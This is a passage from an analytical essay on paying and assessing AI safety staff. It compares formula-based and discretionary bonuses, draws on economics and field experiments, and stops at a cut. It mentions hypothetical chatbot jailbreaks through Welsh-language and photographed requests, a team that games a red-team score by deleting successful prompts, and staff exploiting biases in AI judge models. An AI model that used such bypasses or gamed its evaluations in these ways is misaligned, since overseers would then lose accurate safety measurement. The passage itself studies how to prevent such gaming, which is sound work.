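Suppose a committee can award each member anything from nothing to $20,000. It meets three months after the test and starts with the pool's edit history, which shows that the team deleted 150 prompts in the week before the draw. The team says they were duplicates, but the committee reads them and finds that few were. It asks another group to run them against the chatbot, and 90 succeed. Restoring the deleted prompts would raise the pool's expected rate to about 2.7%.

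The committee also knows about a weakness discovered after the test. An outside researcher found that the chatbot gives forbidden help to anyone who asks in Welsh. The pool contained no Welsh prompts, so the score could not reflect this weakness.

Other evidence favours the team. In the spring it discovered a new type of attack and persuaded the company to delay the launch by three weeks so that the team could build a defence. The delay cost the company sales and did not improve the score, because the pool had no attacks of that type. Last year's chatbot also gives in to about 4% of the prompts in the restored pool, so this year's chatbot is a real improvement.

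Finally, the committee allows for sampling error. If the true rate is 2.7%, a sample of 1,000 prompts will often give a rate half a point higher or lower, so the committee gives no weight to whether the score was above or below 2%.

The committee settles on $12,000 each, taking money off for the deleted prompts and adding some back for the delayed launch. Another committee might have chosen $6,000 or $16,000, and nobody could prove it wrong by calculation.

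A formula could cover all of this, with a penalty for deleting prompts and a payment for justified delays, but only if the company thought of each case in advance. The Department of Labor failed to do this with its job-training centres. A committee only has to recognise each case after it happens.

Discretionary assessment mostly works by deterring gaming before the review. A team that expects the committee to read the edit history gains little by deleting prompts. If a team earns almost as much for honestly reporting 2.1% as for reporting 2.0%, hiding one successful attack no longer gains it $20,000. The team also has a reason to search for new attacks, which the formula doesn't reward. These incentives depend on the team believing that the committee will look carefully and pay what the work deserves.

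### Why staff have to trust the company

If the company refused to pay a formula-based bonus, the team could sue and use its score as evidence. The team could not enforce a discretionary bonus because no court could establish what a three-week delay was worth, so the company could pay nothing even if it privately agreed that the team had done excellent work.

*Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1994) models when a company would keep a promise to pay discretionary bonuses. The company in the model considers only its own profit, so it pays a bonus only if keeping its employees' trust is worth more to it than the money.

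Let *S* be the yearly surplus while staff trust the company, and *F* the yearly surplus from the best formula alone. If the company withholds a bonus of *B*, it saves *B* today. Staff then stop believing in discretionary bonuses, so from next year the company has to rely on the formula and loses *S* − *F* every year. At an interest rate of *r*, a payment of $1 every year from next year onwards is worth 1/*r* dollars today. The company therefore keeps its word if

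*B* ≤ (*S* − *F*)/*r*

Suppose *S* is $10,000 per team member and *r* is 0.2. If *F* is $4,000, the largest bonus the company can credibly promise is $6,000/0.2, or $30,000, which is well above the $20,000 that the committee can award. If *F* is $8,000, the limit is $10,000, and the team has good reason to doubt that it will receive the full $20,000.

### How a better formula can undermine discretion

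The company's formula improved between those two cases, perhaps because somebody devised a better safety test, while its character stayed the same. With the better formula, it had less to lose by breaking its word. Suppose the team will not search for new attacks unless it can count on a bonus of $20,000. With the worse formula, the company can credibly promise that bonus and earns a surplus of $10,000 per member. With the better one, it cannot, so it uses the formula alone and earns $8,000 per member, $2,000 less than before the test improved.

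The working-paper version by Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993) lets readers trace this effect across a range of formulas. It builds on Baker's 1992 model, in which only the worker knows the ratio of effort's effect on the measure to its effect on the real result. The measure's distortion is the variance of that ratio, which is zero for a perfect measure.

The table applies their equations to the values in one of their examples, including an 8% interest rate, with a real success worth $100,000. The bonuses are so large compared with the profit because a success happens only one year in six, even with ideal effort.

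| Distortion of the measure | Formula-based bonus | Discretionary bonus | Expected yearly profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $7,000 | $72,000 | $5,800 |
| 2 | $15,000 | $56,000 | $5,300 |
| 1 | $46,000 | $8,000 | $2,800 |
| 0.5 | $67,000 | $0 | $3,600 |
| 0 | $100,000 | $0 | $6,300 |

As the measure's distortion falls from 3 to 1, the discretionary bonus nearly disappears and profit halves. A moderately good measure is the worst case here because it destroys the trust that the discretionary bonus depends on. Profit recovers only when the measure is good enough to replace judgment altogether.

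A better formula instead raises the largest credible bonus when the activity would not be worth running on the formula alone. A company that broke its word would then have to shut the activity down, so *F* stays at zero and improving the formula raises only *S*. If *S* rises from $4,000 to $5,000 at an interest rate of 0.2, the largest credible bonus rises from $20,000 to $25,000.

Discretionary and formula-based bonuses can each depend on the other. When Baker and colleagues raise the interest rate in their example to 9%, no discretionary bonus is credible on its own, and if distortion is 5, no formula-based bonus is profitable on its own. Under those conditions the two still work together, with a discretionary bonus of about $54,000 and a formula-based one of about $8,000.

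In theory, then, the effect of a better safety test on discretion depends on how good the test already is. Few companies would manage a safety team by its attack success rate alone, and while that remains true, improving the test should make the committee's promises more credible. If tests became good enough to rely on alone, further improvements could start to make those promises less credible.

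Lincoln Electric, a maker of welding equipment, paid workers about half their earnings as a fixed price per item and the other half as a discretionary year-end bonus, based on their supervisors' view of their dependability, cooperation and ideas. The bonuses came to about twice the company's profit after tax, so it could have saved a great deal by cutting them. Baker and colleagues suggest that the payments per item made workers so productive that the company had too much to lose by doing so. They present the case as consistent with their theory, but one successful company is not enough to test it.

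A company can also let its assessors decide how much a measured result should count. Staff then know how the company measures their work but not exactly what each point will earn. The committee might pay the imagined team generously for a fall in its attack success rate if the pool was hard, and very little if the team had trained the chatbot on it. According to the theory, the company is most tempted to break its promise when the measure has understated good work, because it then owes the largest discretionary payment. Fixing part of the rate in advance reduces the temptation, but the company then overpays when the measure overstates the team's work.

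### When companies use discretion

Car dealerships provide some of the best evidence on when companies turn to judgment. Gibbs, Merchant and colleagues (2004), in *Determinants and Effects of Subjectivity in Incentives*, studied 526 department managers at 250 American dealerships. Discretionary bonuses were more common where:

- the dealership invested more in long-term intangible assets;
- departments depended more on one another;
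- the target for the formula-based bonus was hard to reach and missing it had serious consequences;
- the dealership was making a loss.

The first two conditions describe work that a yearly figure for one department measures poorly. For example, a service manager who helps the sales department may get no credit for it in the service department's results. The same can happen to an AI safety team that helps other teams design safer products.

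The other two conditions concern risk. A manager whose large bonus depends on a hard target can miss out through bad luck, and a financial loss may have little to do with how well any one department did. Gibbs and colleagues interpret the discretionary bonuses partly as insurance against such results. But managers have less reason to prevent a bad year if they expect a discretionary bonus after it.

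Discretionary bonuses were more strongly associated with productivity, profitability and satisfaction with pay among managers who had been in their jobs longer. This fits the theory that discretion works better where people trust each other. But managers who distrusted their dealership may have left early, and longer-serving managers may have had bosses who knew their work better. The survey data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

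Discretion is also common in executive pay. *Objective versus Subjective Performance Indicators in Incentive Contracts* cites a 2003 study by Murphy and Oyer, who found that nearly two-thirds of the companies in their sample based bonuses partly on a subjective assessment of individual performance. Microsoft, for example, bases Nadella's bonus partly on a subjective security rating.

Boards seldom overrule a formula once they have the results. The pay-data firm Equilar reported in 2024 that only 35 of 289 companies worth more than $15 billion, or 12%, had used discretion to adjust executives' annual bonuses in the previous year. A company can plan from the start to judge part of a bonus and still never adjust the part set by formula. Transocean was an earlier exception, partly cutting its safety bonus after the Deepwater Horizon explosion.

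Boards may leave a formula's result unchanged because an adjustment is hard to explain to shareholders, or because nobody has told them that a number is suspect. The low rate of adjustment therefore does not show that formulas usually work well.

### Two trials of formulas against judgment

Experiments can separate the effect of discretion from the effect of the kind of company that chooses it. Brown and Andrabi (2022), in *Subjective versus Objective Incentives and Employee Productivity*, randomly assigned 234 private schools in Pakistan to three ways of setting teachers' raises. One group gave every teacher 5%. The other two gave teachers between 0% and 10% according to their rank within the school, which was based on their pupils' progress in tests in one group and on their manager's rating in the other.

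Both kinds of ranking increased test scores by about 0.09 standard deviations compared with the flat raise. Scores also improved on questions from international tests that teachers had no reason to prepare for, so the gains evidently reflected some real learning.

But teachers behaved differently under the two systems. Those ranked by test scores spent an average of 0.76 minutes of each 20-minute observation on test preparation, compared with 0.14 minutes under the flat raise. They also lectured more and used more punitive discipline, and their pupils were more likely to want to change schools. Teachers rated by managers showed no such decline in their teaching, and came to work six more days than those with a flat raise.

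The managers did take test scores into account. When Brown and Andrabi asked them to rate imaginary teachers, they gave pupils' progress about twice as much weight as either attendance or keeping order in class. The teachers knew that scores mattered and that their manager might visit the classroom and see how they were achieving those scores.

This is good evidence that judgment can reduce the shift of effort towards a measured task. The study provides little evidence on whether judgment also reduces cheating, because there was so little cheating under the formula. Teachers marked some of the tests that counted towards their ranking, so the researchers regraded a sample. They found little manipulation, mostly by teachers who had raised marks just enough for pupils to pass, and marking was equally accurate under all three systems.

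The benefits also depended on the manager. Among the fifth of managers whose ratings teachers considered least accurate, discretionary raises had no effect on test scores. The average manager in the study observed each teacher almost five times a year, about twice as often as American principals do, and so was probably better informed than most managers.

A second trial, in the farm advice service of Punjab, Pakistan, compared three kinds of bonus across 131 sub-districts (Genicot, Mansoor and Mansuri, 2026, *Hierarchy and Performance Pay*). The first followed a formula based on digital records of field workers' activity, the second was left to supervisors' discretion, and the third was left to supervisors under light oversight.

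All three schemes led field workers to do more outreach. Under the formula, they mainly made more repeat visits to the same farmers, while those assessed by supervisors who were themselves overseen held more training sessions and covered a wider area. The repeat visits may have helped, and meetings became longer under every scheme, which is not what we would expect from the multitask problem. But the formula counted activity, so it gave workers little reason to seek out new farmers. Oversight also reduced favouritism, which is a risk when supervisors use their judgment but not when a formula is used.

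Neither trial involved safety work. A school manager can form a fair opinion of a lesson by watching it, but a manager at an AI developer may need weeks and outside help to find out whether a new defence works, and may never learn which incidents it prevented.

### Whether trust can hold at AI developers

Arguments for or against trust at AI developers have to be based on theory and on evidence from these other sectors. High staff turnover is a worry because people who expect to leave soon may not wait for a company to keep its promises.

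In theory, discretionary rewards can work despite staff turnover. Baker and colleagues point out that the single long-serving worker in their model could be replaced by a series of workers who each stay for one period, as long as every newcomer learns how the company treated the others. In the Pakistani schools, 23% of teachers left during the year of the trial, and discretionary raises still worked. But that trial did not test the temptation to withhold money, because it fixed in advance what share of teachers would get each raise, so a school saved nothing by rating its staff harshly.

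Turnover does more damage if knowledge of the company's record leaves with the staff. New members of the imagined team may not know whether last year's committee rewarded the launch delay. The company also has less to fear from breaking a promise if the only people who know about it are about to leave. This may partly explain why discretion seemed to work better for long-serving managers at the dealerships.

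Changing priorities are a more serious threat. If there is a chance *q* each year that the arrangement ends, for example because a reorganisation dissolves the team, the theory replaces an interest rate of *s* with

*r* = (*s* + *q*)/(1 − *q*)

With an interest rate of 0.2 and a one-in-five chance of ending, *r* is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. In the earlier case with *S* at $10,000 and *F* at $4,000, the largest credible bonus falls from $30,000 to $12,000.

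The company may also come to value the work less. If it decides that releasing models quickly matters more than searching for new attacks, *S* might fall from $10,000 to $6,000. The largest credible bonus is then $10,000, even if the team is certain to survive. A developer that expects its safety work to become more valuable can credibly promise a larger bonus, because it has more to lose by breaking its word.

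Baker and colleagues saw this kind of loss of trust at IBM in the early 1990s. The company had long promised lifetime employment. As its prospects worsened, it introduced early retirement schemes that it called voluntary, but many employees did not believe they were. IBM then reorganised into smaller units and relied more on measured results such as revenue and profit, as the theory predicts when employees no longer trust a company's promises. The collapse of its mainframe business might have led it to make these changes anyway.

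Rapid growth can also make judgment less accurate. Baker and colleagues describe a law firm, a composite of several real ones, whose founders at first knew every partner's work and divided the profits as they saw fit. As the firm grew, a committee took over. Partners complained that the committee knew too little to judge them, and it turned to figures such as billable hours. A developer that doubles its staff in a year could go through the same change much faster.

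Rewards for delaying a launch are probably the hardest to make credible, because everyone at the company can see the lost sales but nobody can point to the incidents that the delay prevented. The executive who agreed to the delay may have left before the review, and a successor under pressure to release the next model may regard it as a mistake. A team that foresees this will spend its time on the attack success rate, which any future committee is sure to look at.

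## How discretionary assessment is itself manipulated

In Baker and colleagues' trust model, the danger is that a company refuses to pay for work it knows was good. But even a company that keeps every promise can reward the wrong people, because its assessors have their own interests and blind spots. Almost all the evidence on this comes from banks, government offices and experiments, since AI developers publish very little about how they review safety staff.

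In a hypothetical case, an engineer discovers two weeks before a launch that the chatbot gives forbidden help when users send a photo of a request instead of typing it. The company postpones the launch by three weeks to fix the problem. At year's end, the engineer's manager rates everyone on the team from 1 to 5, and the ratings determine their bonuses.

### Lenient and bunched ratings

Managers can be lenient, giving higher ratings than the work deserves, or they can bunch ratings, giving nearly everyone the same one. If the whole team gets a 4, an engineer who reported a safety weakness gains nothing over a colleague who noticed it and kept quiet.

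A manager can have either habit without acting in bad faith. Suppose the quality of work on the team follows a bell curve with an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. The manager's impression is 5 for the engineer and 1 for a careless colleague, but impressions are partly error. If the errors also have a standard deviation of 1, the best estimates are halfway between the impressions and the average, at 4 and 2. If the manager rarely sees the work and the errors are twice as large, the best estimates are 3.4 and 2.6.

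Suppose also that the manager minds underrating people three times as much as overrating them by the same amount, perhaps because underrated staff complain. The manager's best choice is then to give ratings that each have a 75% chance of being too high.

| How well the manager knows the work | Best estimates | Ratings the manager gives |
|---|---|---|
| Well | 4.0 and 2.0 | 4.5 and 2.5 |
| Poorly | 3.4 and 2.6 | 4.0 and 3.2 |

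With less knowledge, the manager gives ratings that are closer together and slightly higher on average.

*The Determinants and Performance Effects of Managers' Performance Evaluation Biases* (Bol, 2011) found that managers gave more lenient and more closely bunched ratings when information about performance took more effort to gather, and when they had strong relationships with their staff. Safety work is often hard to assess, so managers are likely to do both when they review safety staff.

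In Bol's study, employees improved less after managers bunched ratings close together, but lenient ratings were associated with better performance later. Bol's explanation is that generous ratings motivate people because they seem fairer, although managers might also be generous to people they expect to improve. Leniency can still be harmful in safety work, because a company that believes a careless reviewer's high rating may put that reviewer in charge of a riskier launch.

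Frederiksen, Kahn and Lange (2015) found that ratings at a Scandinavian service company varied widely from one supervisor to another. Some supervisors may get better work out of people, and others may rate more leniently. If bonuses depend on ratings across the whole company, staff have a reason to join a lenient supervisor's team.

### Favouritism

In an experiment by Brandts (2015), managers rated employees too favourably if they had hired them, or too harshly if they had chosen not to hire them. Employees who had joined without the manager choosing them shared these biases. If an engineer's manager had wanted someone else for the job, the manager might give the engineer less credit for a discovery, and asking colleagues for a second opinion might not correct the rating.

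A company can prevent some leniency by limiting how many people get each rating. The American Accounting Association's *Subjective Performance Evaluation and Forward-Looking Implications* summarises a study of such a system, in which supervisors still gave higher ratings to people they had worked with for longer and lower ratings to people whose age differed more from their own. The first pattern could reflect weak performers leaving early rather than favouritism, but the second is harder to explain that way. The limit also makes favouritism more harmful to colleagues, because every undeserved top rating takes one away from somebody else.

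### A bank that let managers weigh the measures

One way to restrain managers is to give them a list of measures to consider. In theory, a longer list can also reduce distortion. Gibbons and Kaplan describe a company that pays for an additional measure, which can align what the company rewards more closely with what it values.

Ittner, Larcker and Meyer (2003) studied Global Financial Services, a large international retail bank that based bonuses on a balanced scorecard of financial and non-financial measures and let managers decide how to weigh them. According to a summary by the accounting professor James R. Martin, managers ignored some measures on the scorecard, added considerations of their own and changed their criteria from one period to the next. Staff complained of favouritism, and the bank eventually abandoned the scorecard.

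The managers also weighted the measures in ways that defeated much of the scorecard's purpose. They gave more weight to financial measures than to non-financial ones, and more to measures with targets than to those without. Non-financial measures that better predicted financial results did not get more weight, although economic theory suggests they should.

A safety team's scorecard could fail in the same way. Suppose one engineer scores 5 for finding new attacks and 2 for finishing reviews on time, while a colleague scores 2 and 5. If the manager gives deadlines 80% of the weight and discoveries 20%, the engineer gets 2.6 and the colleague 4.4. Swapping the weights reverses the results. A manager who chooses the weights after seeing the scores can justify either result with accurate numbers. Even a manager with no favourite might lean towards deadlines, because they come with a target, which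 discoveries usually lack.

The complaints at the bank do not show how much favouritism there was. Some managers may have changed the weights for good reasons that their staff could not see.

### Hiding the assessor's identity in China

Influence activities are hard to study because people conceal them, and because someone who helps the boss may simply be helpful. To address these problems, de Janvry, He and colleagues (2023) ran a field experiment with two provincial governments in China, reported in *Subjective Performance Evaluation, Influence Activities, and Bureaucratic Work Behavior*.

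The study covered 3,785 recent graduates in junior public jobs across 788 townships. They were clerks, teachers and nurses on two-year contracts. Most were eager for a permanent post, which depended on a supervisor's assessment. Each had two supervisors, a party leader and an administrative leader, who both assigned work. Staff reportedly tried to please the one who would assess them by taking on that supervisor's projects, making tea or collecting the supervisor's children from school.

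De Janvry and colleagues randomly picked one of each employee's two supervisors as the assessor. In September 2017 they told two-thirds of the employees which supervisor it was. The other third knew only that each supervisor was equally likely to be the assessor. The researchers did not tell the supervisors which of them had been picked. In June 2018 both supervisors and up to five co-workers rated each employee from 1 to 7, but only the assessor's rating counted towards a permanent post.

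Hiding the assessor's identity makes it less worthwhile to please one person. Suppose an hour of generally useful work raises an employee's rating from either of two supervisors by 1 point, while an hour on one supervisor's pet project raises the rating from that supervisor by 1.5 points and from the other by nothing. An employee who knows which supervisor will do the assessment gains most by working on that supervisor's project. If either supervisor is equally likely to do it, an hour on a pet project adds only 0.75 points on average, so the employee does better with the useful work.

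When employees knew which of their two supervisors was the assessor, that supervisor rated them 0.31 points (0.24 standard deviations) higher than the other did. When they did not know, there was no clear gap. The assessor was chosen at random, so the gap cannot have come from selecting kinder assessors. Assessors also did not seem to supervise differently. Some had learned of their role anyway, but the gap was almost the same whether or not they knew.

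Employees exerted much of this influence through real work. Those who knew which supervisor would assess them did more tasks for that supervisor, were more likely to consider those tasks their most important, and improved more in the areas that the supervisor valued. Such work harms the organisation only if it displaces more useful work. De Janvry and colleagues could not observe flattery or personal favours directly, but they found that employees who knew their assessor were about 3 percentage points more likely to call their relationship with their supervisors the hardest part of the job.

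Hiding the assessor's identity seems to have improved the work as a whole:

| Measure | Change when employees did not know the assessor |
|---|---|
| Colleagues' rating (1–7) | +0.22 |
| Assessor's rating (1–7) | +0.05, which could be chance |
| Other supervisor's rating (1–7) | +0.22 |
| Monthly pay | +49 yuan, or 2.3% |

Colleagues' ratings rose by about as much as the gap between graduates of four-year and three-year colleges. Pay is useful evidence because part of it depended on records such as attendance and overtime. Nurses earned about 116 yuan more a month, equivalent to the pay for nearly six extra night shifts, but this estimate is imprecise because it is based on only 193 nurses.

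The experiment also found that assessors gave higher ratings to employees from their own home county, but only when the employees knew who the assessor was. If the assessors had simply favoured people from home, they should have rated them higher even when the employees didn't know who was assessing them. It seems that employees found it easier to win over an assessor from home.

The evidence has limits. About a quarter of employees left the sample before the end, though at similar rates in both groups. The colleagues' ratings are also opinions, and probably generous ones, since on average 71% of an employee's colleagues placed that employee in the top 10% of the organisation. Competitive recruitment may partly explain this. Hiding the assessor's identity also had no clear effect on who got a permanent post.

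De Janvry and colleagues warn that the method may not help if one supervisor is a much better judge than the other. This could easily be true at an AI developer, where a head of product might see the engineer's work without understanding it. The method also encourages only work that both supervisors value. If both want the product out on time, an engineer who does not know which of them will decide still has a reason to keep quiet about the photographed requests.

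### Judging a decision by how it turned out

Performance assessment takes place after the events, so the assessor usually knows whether a decision turned out well. Suppose 100 careful reviewers and 100 careless ones each approve one launch, and serious incidents follow two of the careful reviewers' launches and six of the careless reviewers'. If the company punishes everyone whose launch led to an incident and rewards everyone else, it punishes two careful reviewers and rewards 94 careless ones.

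Outcomes give some information, since six of the eight reviewers with an incident were careless. But the great majority of reviewers have no incident, and that is very weak evidence of whether any one of them was careful.

An engineer who delays a launch by raising a problem is especially vulnerable to discretionary assessment, because nobody can see the incident that the delay prevented. Even if the company had launched anyway, and the chance of serious misuse was 10%, the warning would have looked like a false alarm nine times out of ten.

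Numbers that assessors already know can also affect their judgment of unrelated work. *When should managers use discretion*, an overview of accounting research, describes a study in which supervisors unintentionally shifted their ratings towards a known result on a separate task. This is a serious problem for a committee meant to correct a misleading score, because if a team games its attack success rate, the low figure may also improve the committee's opinion of the team's research and teamwork.

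The same study found that supervisors raised ratings to make up for bad luck on the measured task but did not lower them after good luck. Suppose luck adds 10 points to a team's result in half the years and subtracts 10 in the rest. A committee that fully corrects for the bad years but not the good ones will overstate the team's performance by 5 points on average. Staff can exploit this by explaining every bad result at length and saying nothing about the lucky ones.

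### Assessors who want the product released

The person who rates the engineer may also have wanted the launch to go ahead. There seems to be no public study of how this affects reviews of safety staff, so the argument rests on theory and on evidence from other kinds of work. Bol found that managers respond to their own incentives when they rate people, and Benson found that sales managers treated their staff differently when their own quotas were at stake.

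A manager who lost a bonus because of the delay could leave the delay out of the review and write instead that the engineer communicates poorly or has trouble setting priorities. Either comment might be true, and the company would struggle to prove that the delay had influenced the rating.

An engineer who expects such a review has a reason to stay silent. Suppose raising the problem would lower the engineer's rating from a top one, worth $20,000, to a middling one, worth $12,000. If the engineer says nothing, there is a 10% chance of an incident, and a 50% chance that an investigation would then reveal the silence and cost the engineer the whole $20,000. Silence therefore has an expected cost of $1,000, which leaves the engineer $7,000 better off on average than reporting. The company, however, would gain $100,000 on average from a report, because a $100,000 delay would avoid a 10% chance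 of a $2 million incident.

Pressure can also lead assessors to reward too much caution. An assessor whose standing depends on avoiding incidents may reward staff for objecting to everything, including harmless products. Staff would then have an incentive to raise trivial problems, which could make it harder for managers to notice serious ones.

### Executive bonuses for environmental and social goals

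Directors face a similar problem when they assess chief executives on goals that are hard to measure. Many companies now tie executive bonuses to environmental, social and governance (ESG) goals, such as reducing emissions or improving workplace safety.

In *The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation*, the law professors Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022) examined these goals at S&P 100 companies. They object that the goals usually cover only some interests of a few groups. A chief executive who pursues them may neglect everything else that matters to employees, customers or neighbours, as the multitask problem predicts. They also found that companies disclosed so little that outsiders could seldom tell whether a goal gave executives a real incentive or just added to their pay. Shareholders have the same doubt about Microsoft's 140% security rating for Nadella, for which the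 company gave reasons but no rule.

Badawi and Bartlett's *ESG Overperformance?* compared how often large American companies reported that their executives had met ESG and financial goals. Executives missed the ESG goals far less often.

A goal that executives almost always meet provides little incentive, even when the bonus for meeting it is large. Suppose a safety goal carries a $750,000 bonus, and an executive who works hard has a 98% chance of meeting it while one who ignores it has a 93% chance. Working hard raises the executive's average payout by only $37,500, and most of the bonus is, like a salary, almost certain to be paid either way.

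Defenders of such goals can point out that a high success rate does not prove that the goals are easy or the assessors lenient. A chief executive can make sure that staff finish a training programme, but cannot control a recession that reduces revenue. Executives may also put more effort into goals that attract public attention. Defenders can also argue that even a small bonus shows the rest of the company what its leaders consider important. On this view, poor disclosure is a reason to publish better targets and results instead of dropping the goals.

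These replies have some force, but if the first is right, and executives meet their goals because the goals consist of activities they control, then the bonuses reward work done and may reveal little about results. The gap between ESG and financial goals is therefore a reason to examine what each goal measured, but it cannot by itself show that directors manipulated the ratings.

### How well anyone can judge safety research

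An assessor with no favourites and no stake in the launch still has to be able to recognise good work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) provides rare evidence on this from AI safety. It tests whether AI models can judge proposals for safety research, which required measuring how far human researchers agree.

Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored 135 proposals written by the model Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs. Baig and colleagues then checked how often researchers from different pairs preferred the same proposal.

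| Judgments compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| After discussion, with strong confidence | 68% |
| The 92 pairs of proposals in the final test | 77% |

Agreement by chance would be 50%. Discussion did not help overall, and agreement was clearly better than chance only when a researcher reported strong confidence after discussion, which happened in fewer than a fifth of the comparisons. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgments in which the researcher's scores for the two proposals differed by at least two points, so the 77% is an estimate for relatively clear cases. A stricter method, which uses only pairs of proposals that another researcher had scored in full, gives 83% but covers just 50 of the 92 pairs.

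Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy. Suppose one proposal in each pair is better, and each researcher independently picks it with probability *p*. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is *p*² + (1 − *p*)². An agreement rate of 77% then implies that each researcher is right about 87% of the time, and a rate of 53% implies about 62%. But researchers who share the same mistaken beliefs can agree often and still be wrong.

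Managers might do better at reviewing staff than these researchers did at judging proposals, because a manager can look at a year of finished work and question the person who did it, while a proposal describes work that nobody has done yet. The researchers also initially had about six minutes per proposal, and some proposals fell outside their expertise. A reader of the *TASTE* announcement on the forum LessWrong doubted that the judges had enough resources to reach a considered opinion. In 23% of disagreements, somebody had misread the proposal or both researchers found it confusing, and more time would probably have prevented some of these. But another 44% came from differences over what would work or what mattered, which could also divide two managers reviewing the same engineer.

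A staff review is harder in other ways, because a manager may have a bonus at stake and a history with the people whose work they judge, while the researchers in the study had neither. If honest experts often disagree, a company can't easily tell a biased rating from an honest mistake, so favouritism and pressure are harder to detect in safety research than in work that is easier to judge.

Replacing the manager with an AI model would not solve this yet. The best model in the study, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices 60% of the time, and the others did little or no better than chance. Reversing the order of the proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Staff who learned of these biases could write their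 self-assessments to exploit them.

### Formula-based and discretionary assessment compared

The table compares how each kind of assessment handles the main problems in reviewing safety staff. Most of its entries rest on theory and evidence from other sectors.

| Problem | Formula-based assessment | Discretionary assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Inflated scores | The rule pays for any score that meets it, so the motive is strong, especially just short of a threshold | An assessor can discount a suspicious score, but may not look, or may let it colour the rest of the review |
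| Hidden incidents | If pay rises as the count falls, every report costs staff money | An assessor can reward reporting, but staff stay silent if they expect blame |
| Neglected unmeasured work | It earns nothing | It can earn a reward if the assessor notices it, so staff favour work that the assessor sees and values |
| Favouritism | There is little room for it once the rule is fixed, though managers can set easier targets for some people | There is a lot of room for it, especially when the quality of the work is hard to judge |
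| Pressure from above | It acts on the targets, definitions and data | It acts on the rating itself and may leave no trace |
| Ease of later checking | Anyone with the rule and the data can recalculate the payment, but not tell whether the data are honest | Checking is difficult, because honest assessors can reach different ratings from the same evidence |

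## Measurement and pay designs that make gaming harder

A company that sets pay partly by formula and partly by judgment can still change what staff know about the measure, who does the measuring, how much money depends on the result and when that money is paid. The case for most of these remedies rests on theory and on evidence from other sectors. AI developers' own records provide evidence mainly about outside reviews.

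### Keeping staff unsure of the measure

Manheim discusses several ways to make a measure harder to exploit, of which secrecy is the simplest. If the imagined team doesn't know which attacks the company will use, it can't train the chatbot on them and has to make the chatbot resist attacks in general. This works only if the team understands the goal, since otherwise its rewards look arbitrary. Secrecy also becomes less effective over time, because people see who gets rewarded and work out why, and managers whose own results depend on the figures may leak the details. Manheim therefore thinks secrecy suits measures that an organisation uses once and replaces, like school exams.

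A company can also choose its criteria after the work is done. It might collect five measures, look at how staff achieved them and discard any that someone has manipulated. But the person choosing may use the weights to justify a decision already made, as the bank managers who reweighted their scorecard could. Manheim suggests leaving only part of the measure, such as the weights, to be decided afterwards by someone not directly involved, though staff would still get their feedback late.

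Randomisation removes that person's discretion. The company announces the possible sets of weights in advance and draws one at random at the end of the year. Nobody can choose weights to favour a friend, but the weights then fit the company's goals less closely, and staff may resent losing money to chance.

Diversification means adding indicators so that previously unmeasured work counts. It fails if the same trick works on every indicator. Testing pupils in more subjects doesn't help if they cheat on every test, and a second attack score would add little if the imagined team maintained both pools of attacks.

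Manheim also suggests "pre-gaming", in which designers imagine how people would exploit a measure before adopting it. An AI developer could ask its red team to look for loopholes in a proposed bonus rule as well as flaws in the chatbot. This takes little effort, but a company that adds a clause for every loophole may end up dictating how people do their jobs.

### When uncertain weights work

Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that civil service candidates would study the whole syllabus if they could not predict the questions. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, worked out when uncertainty about how pay is determined similarly makes people work on all their tasks.

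Ederer and colleagues model a worker who has two measurable tasks and finds one of them easier. The employer needs both done but doesn't know which is easier for the worker. If the rates of pay for the two tasks are equal and known, the worker does only the easier one. Offering a choice of pay plans doesn't solve this, because a plan that pays enough extra to get workers to do a task they dislike also attracts workers who find that task easy, and they then do nothing else. In the design Ederer and colleagues propose, a coin toss decides which task earns the higher rate, and the worker learns the result only after doing the work.

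Suppose a member of the imagined team has ten days to divide between hardening the chatbot and searching for new attacks, and an outside panel can now measure both. Searching is more tiring, and the member would give up $200 a day to avoid the extra tiredness. Under known rates, each kind of work earns $1,000 a day. Under the coin toss, one earns $2,000 a day and the other nothing. The member would give up $100 to avoid an even chance of winning or losing $2,000, and $400 if the stake were $4,000. The table shows what each plan is worth to the member after subtracting these amounts for tiredness and risk.

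| Days hardening, searching | Known rates | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 0 | $10,000 | $7,500 |
| 7, 3 | $9,400 | $9,000 |
| 6, 4 | $9,200 | $9,100 |
| 5, 5 | $9,000 | $9,000 |

With known rates, the member does no searching. With the coin toss, the member's best choice is six days of hardening and four of searching, because a more even split protects against an unfavorable toss. This leaves the member $900 worse off than with known rates, $800 from tiring work and $100 from risk, and the company may have to raise pay to compensate.

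A member who didn't mind risk would still spend all ten days hardening. Ederer and colleagues prove that some plan with known rates works better than the coin toss if staff are too tolerant of risk, if the employer already knows which task staff find easier, or if the employer has little need for both tasks to be done. The coin toss works better when, for example, staff only slightly prefer one task. The comparison covers only plans that pay a constant rate per unit of measured work.

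An AI developer needs both hardening and searching, and its engineers probably know better than their managers which is easier. Their attitude to risk is less certain, since an engineer with millions of dollars in stock may hardly care whether a bonus is $8,000 or $12,000. The coin toss also doesn't discourage inflating a score, because deleting hard prompts still earns as much on average.

### Hidden tests that change every year

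The test itself is the easiest thing to keep secret. If a separate group writes a held-out test and runs it on the finished chatbot, the team can't delete prompts, train on them or pick the best of several runs.

A hidden test is hard to keep hidden because the team needs to see which attacks succeeded to fix the weaknesses. Suppose 20 of 1,000 secret attacks succeed, and the group running the test hands over those 20 and replaces only them. If the chatbot always answers the same prompt in the same way, it will resist the other 980 attacks again next year. If new attacks still succeed 2% of the time, an average of 0.4 of the 20 replacements will succeed. The attack success rate would then fall from 2% to 0.04% without any improvement in resistance to new attacks. To avoid this, the group has to score next year's chatbot only on new prompts, which makes the test more expensive.

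Secrecy also makes results harder to check. According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic advises developers to document their test setups so that others can reproduce the results. A developer could publish the number of attempts, the grading rules and the margin of error, but show the prompts only to an auditor.

### Pairing each indicator with another

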